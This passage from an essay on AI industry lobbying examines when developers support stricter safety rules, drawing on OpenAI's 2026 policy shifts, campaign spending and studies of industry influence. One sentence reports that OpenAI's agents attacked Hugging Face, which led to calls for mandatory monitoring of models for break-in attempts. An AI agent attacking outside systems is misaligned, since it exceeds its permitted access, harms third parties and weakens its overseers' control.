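times its own. With five firms that all comply, the rule has to cost the others only 1.25 times as much. If just three of the five comply, it has to cost the other two 2.5 times as much, because some of the customers they lose will go to the exempt firms. An American developer that competes with foreign models outside a law's reach would therefore have less reason to support the law.

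Kennard tested this idea on the 2009 Waxman–Markey climate bill. Firms in areas with coal reserves would probably find it harder to cut emissions, so Kennard used location as a rough measure of costs. Among 2,724 firms, a firm's odds of supporting the bill were about 40% higher with a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of its competitors in such areas. The firm's own location made no clear difference. Although the cost measure is indirect, the result is evidence against the view that an industry lobbies as a single bloc.

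A company can also learn from a first rule that it would gain from a second. Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest electricity company, opposed a renewable-energy standard that voters approved in 2004. It then found that it could comply easily, while competitors with older gas plants could not. In 2007 it joined the campaign for a stricter standard. The pessimistic models leave out the possibility that a company will start to support tighter rules after learning how its costs compare with its rivals'.

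Anthropic's support for regulation could have the same motive, if strict rules would cost OpenAI or Meta much more. The company would also fund the same campaigns if it sincerely believed that advanced AI is dangerous. Its position on a rule that cost it more than its rivals would help distinguish the two explanations.

On some subjects the industry is much closer to a single lobby. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, wants one national standard in place of state laws. It promotes its chief economist's estimate that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A congressional staffer interviewed in 2024 told Wei, Ezell and colleagues that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation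 of general-purpose AI (*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*). Another interviewee thought that politicians defer most readily to what looks like an industry consensus. A public split between large developers makes the industry look less united.

The split also eases the free-riding problem that Olson described, because campaigners for strict rules now depend on a few rich companies and investors instead of many small donors. Those funders' interests may change, though.

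### What OpenAI asked for

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation". In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane, the company's chief of global affairs, asked Congress for common testing, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and clear incident-reporting rules. He wanted these duties to cover only the few well-funded laboratories that build the most capable models.

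A request for national rules can be a request for stricter duties, an end to state laws, or both. A developer that expects state laws to eventually cost it more than a national law would support the national law if it replaced the state laws, but oppose it if it were added to them. OpenAI's statements on whether a national law should replace state laws changed during 2026.

| Month in 2026 | Duties it supported | Position on state laws |
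|---|---|---|
| June | Safety plans, audits, incident reports, security, protection for whistleblowers | Congress would override state laws on frontier safety |
| July | Much the same | States should pass matching laws until there is a national one |
| August | Monitoring and security throughout a model's development | California should add these to SB 53 |
| September | Mandatory national testing, assessment and reporting | States should keep acting until Congress does |

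OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) announced the June proposal, which builds on the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, describes it as a trade in which OpenAI asks Congress to impose the proposed duties and, in exchange, to preempt state laws on the same subject.

In July its tone towards the states was wary. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, praised the three states for aligning their laws but warned of "policy creep" and a confusing patchwork. He also thought states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. This amounts to support for laws like SB 53 in more states, but less enthusiasm for states that go much further.

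The September essay did not mention preemption explicitly. It said that matching state laws need not mean "freezing requirements in place", and it endorsed four Californian bills, including the two on AI auditors. But the phrase "until Congress acts" leaves open what OpenAI would want afterwards. If OpenAI supports the revised FRONTIER Act, which would let stricter state laws stand, the case that it mainly wants preemption becomes much weaker.

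OpenAI endorsed all four bills after the legislature had passed them, so its support could influence only Newsom's decision to sign them. Lehane conceded that the company had declined to endorse some of the bills earlier and had reconsidered after the recent jump in AI capabilities.

OpenAI's August request to California is the clearest case so far of a developer asking lawmakers to tighten a modest AI safety law that it had opposed. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but a year later it asked the state to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to break into other systems (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

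The request came a month after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so SB 53 may have had little to do with the change of mind. OpenAI needed to reassure regulators and investors, and it had already strengthened its monitoring, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". Like the developer with a testing team in the earlier example, it would now pay less than an unprepared rival to comply with a new law, although it had invested because of an accident rather than a first law.

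Wei and colleagues cite press reports that many AI companies that favour regulation publicly are much less supportive in meetings with officials. Critics of OpenAI see Brockman's donations as a similar inconsistency. OpenAI's public position still has some effect, because opponents of an audit requirement can no longer easily claim that every leading developer thinks audits are unworkable.

### Strict rules as a barrier to entry

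The economist George Stigler's 1971 theory of regulatory capture suggests the opposite worry, that established firms may want strict rules because newcomers find them harder to meet. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control systems company, raised this objection to OpenAI's August proposals. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra staff, technology and internal reviews could form a "moat" around established developers, though he accepted that the protections might also be necessary. OpenAI had used the same reasoning against state rules a year earlier, warning Newsom that "early-stage teams often cannot" absorb the costs.

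The size of the barrier depends on which companies the rule covers. Suppose the new duties cost every covered developer $20 million a year. That is 4% of revenue for a developer at SB 53's $500 million threshold and 0.04% for one with revenue of $50 billion. A start-up pays nothing until it crosses the threshold. The cost is therefore highest, relative to revenue, for medium-sized developers that have just crossed it, and some might limit their growth to stay exempt.

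Fixed thresholds also reach smaller firms over time. Ball (2025) warns in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that some of them may lack the means to comply. He would regulate companies instead of models, as SB 53's revenue test already does to some extent.

Experts on AI policy have worried less about barriers to entry than about weak rules. In 2024 most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed were concerned that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none. Only three interviews touched on companies using policy to affect competition. In one, an economist thought regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars, because that cost alone keeps most firms out. Another expert thought developers had no reason to build such barriers until they had a successful business to protect. That argument is weaker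 now that OpenAI and Anthropic are large commercial companies.

OpenAI's proposals would exempt start-ups, and Lehane opposed turning safety rules into restrictions on open models, which anyone can download and which compete with OpenAI's products on price. A company that mainly wanted to keep out small competitors would probably have asked for the opposite. The proposals could still hurt rivals of similar size that have spent less on monitoring. That effect would fit Kennard's account better than Stigler's.

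If established developers do want barriers, regulation could tighten quickly with their help, but it might tighten in the wrong places. A developer would have reason to promote duties that its rivals find expensive, whether or not those duties reduce the risk of a catastrophe, and to resist useful duties that cost every developer the same. Callander worries about a version of this problem, in which early firms lobby for standards that suit their own technology.

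### Money and public attention

The AI industry spent heavily on the 2026 elections but still faced hostile voters. Two-thirds of American voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to an NBC exit poll cited by NDTV Profit. Voters in 43 cities approved limits on data centers. Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina, normally a safe state for her party.

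The two AI networks also spent less than their reputation suggested. Together they spent about $117 million, while Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, spent $166 million and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million. Late in October, Leading the Future still had $34 million in cash. Its critics thought it had held back because voters disliked its cause, but it may have been saving the money for the next Congress.

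The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that business money works chiefly in disputes that get little public attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he examined rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted as long as voters ignored the subject. Politicians had little to gain from learning about it, so they relied on the managers' expertise and often left the details to informal committees. Managers had less control over what governments did about executive pay, because it angered the public.

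AI now seems to matter to voters, but polls differ on how much. The NBC exit poll suggests that it weighed heavily with many voters, but HR NEWS reported shortly before the election that voters did not rank AI high among the issues deciding their votes. People may well say that a subject matters when a pollster asks about it, but care more about prices or health care.

Salience can also differ between clauses of the same law. Many voters would notice a vote on whether the state may shut down a dangerous model, but few would follow an argument over which loss-of-control incidents a developer must report or what an auditor needs to know. Culpepper's account therefore predicts that developers will do worst when a legislature votes soon after a disaster and best when officials write the detailed rules a year later.

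New York's RAISE Act fits this prediction because negotiators removed its ban on risky releases after the legislature had passed it. Colorado's task force also did some of its work in private. Each state had other reasons for the change, so these cases are only suggestive.

Defenders of the status quo have an advantage even when the public is paying attention to AI. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Opponents of a strict bill can therefore concentrate on the senators whose voters care least about AI. But the industry can still lose. In 2026, Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI bill that the CCIA had asked him to veto.

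Public attention may also fade before a second law comes up. Freitas-Groff argues that narrowly passed ballot measures last so long because people stop thinking about them. If attention does fade, developers would face a strict proposal while voters were angry and a much easier contest a few years later. Writing scheduled increases in duties into the first law would help reformers because the decision would be made while voters are paying attention.

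### Influence through information

Companies influence policy through more than donations and threats. Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, before any of the American laws on catastrophic risk had passed. They showed each interviewee a list of ways an industry can influence government and asked which mattered most for AI.

Participants in fifteen interviews named *agenda-setting*, which means steering what policymakers discuss and which solutions they consider. Participants in thirteen named direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners. They named influence over academic research in ten interviews and control over information, such as withholding facts about how a company built its model, in nine. They named donations and gifts as important at the time in only four.

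Some of these methods involve no pressure. Interviewees described companies that presented their own voluntary policies as a model for regulation, or that moved discussions into technical details where they knew much more than the officials. One interviewee compared this to arguing with an army about its own statistics. A legislator who adopts a company's idea this way may believe she judged it independently, and she may be right that the idea is good. SB 53 requires developers to publish safety plans of a kind some were already writing voluntarily. This requirement could result from agenda-setting, sensible borrowing from existing practice, or both.

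The study records what knowledgeable outsiders believed in early 2024. Wei and his co-authors chose interviewees partly through personal referrals and did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The number of interviews that mention a channel does not measure how much it changes policy. Donations would probably rank higher today, because both super PAC networks formed after the interviews. Most interviewees did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy.

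A later study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), looked for influence over information in written comments to American federal agencies, which anyone can read. Agencies usually invite these comments from the public when they plan a rule or want advice. The researchers collected comments on 40 requests about AI from ten agencies and kept 2,664 after removing very short comments, duplicates and mass campaigns. They then used language models to find every source each comment cited, checked samples by hand, and compared different kinds of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

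In comments of the same length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, which suggests that companies were not overwhelming regulators with published evidence. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses, so companies may leave the legal arguments to the associations that represent them.

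Businesses cited their own work in about half of their comments, and the differences from other groups were too small to be reliable. Of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis, 38 organisations of several kinds produced more than half of all citations to their own work, and only ten of them were businesses.

These findings count against one way an industry might dominate regulators, but citation counts don't capture a company's main advantage. Without citing anything, a developer can describe an unpublished test or warn that a rule would be impossible to follow, and officials may be unable to check such claims unless an earlier law has made developers report incidents or disclose test results. Tran and colleagues also did not examine how commenters used the evidence they cited or whether it changed what the agencies did, and many of the requests had not yet led to a rule. Earlier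 research that they review found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have more influence over final rules, so a short comment from a large company may still be very influential.

### Which rules companies are likely to fight

The assumptions of the pessimistic models fit some rules much better than others.

| Kind of rule | Positions in 2026 | Likely effect on tightening |
|---|---|---|
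| Safety plans and incident reports for the largest developers | OpenAI and Public First support them | Opposition from large developers is weak |
| Independent audits | OpenAI supports them but would prefer a federal requirement | The dispute moves to who sets the standards |
| Power to block or shut down a model | Anthropic's chief executive has proposed a power to block; OpenAI wants shared standards for when to stop | Support is uncertain until a bill names who decides |
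| Duties for smaller developers | OpenAI wants to exempt them | Opposition is likely to be broad |
| A national law that overrides state laws | CCIA and Leading the Future want a single national framework; Public First objects unless federal safeguards are adequate | Could stop states from tightening |

Liccardo, the congressman whom Leading the Future's Democratic arm endorsed, thinks disclosure and outside audit requirements could move quickly. He told Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that both large developers and safety advocates already support them. AI companies therefore cannot be assumed to act as one or always want weaker rules on these requirements. Developers and advocates may still disagree on the details, where Culpepper would expect business to have the most influence.

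Trade associations and investors with stakes in many young companies fit the pessimistic models better. An investor in 50 start-ups has little to gain from a rule that helps OpenAI or Anthropic against a close rival, and may lose if the rule is later extended to smaller firms. These groups also have the most to gain from a single national rule that keeps state requirements low, and the industry comes closest to acting together in the dispute over such a rule.

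The evidence on how the largest developers behave is thinnest for rules that would impose burdens they have not already taken on. OpenAI asked for compulsory monitoring after it had built much of its own. Anthropic has gone further by proposing that regulators be able to block a release, but neither company has had to decide whether to keep supporting such a power when an official was about to use it.
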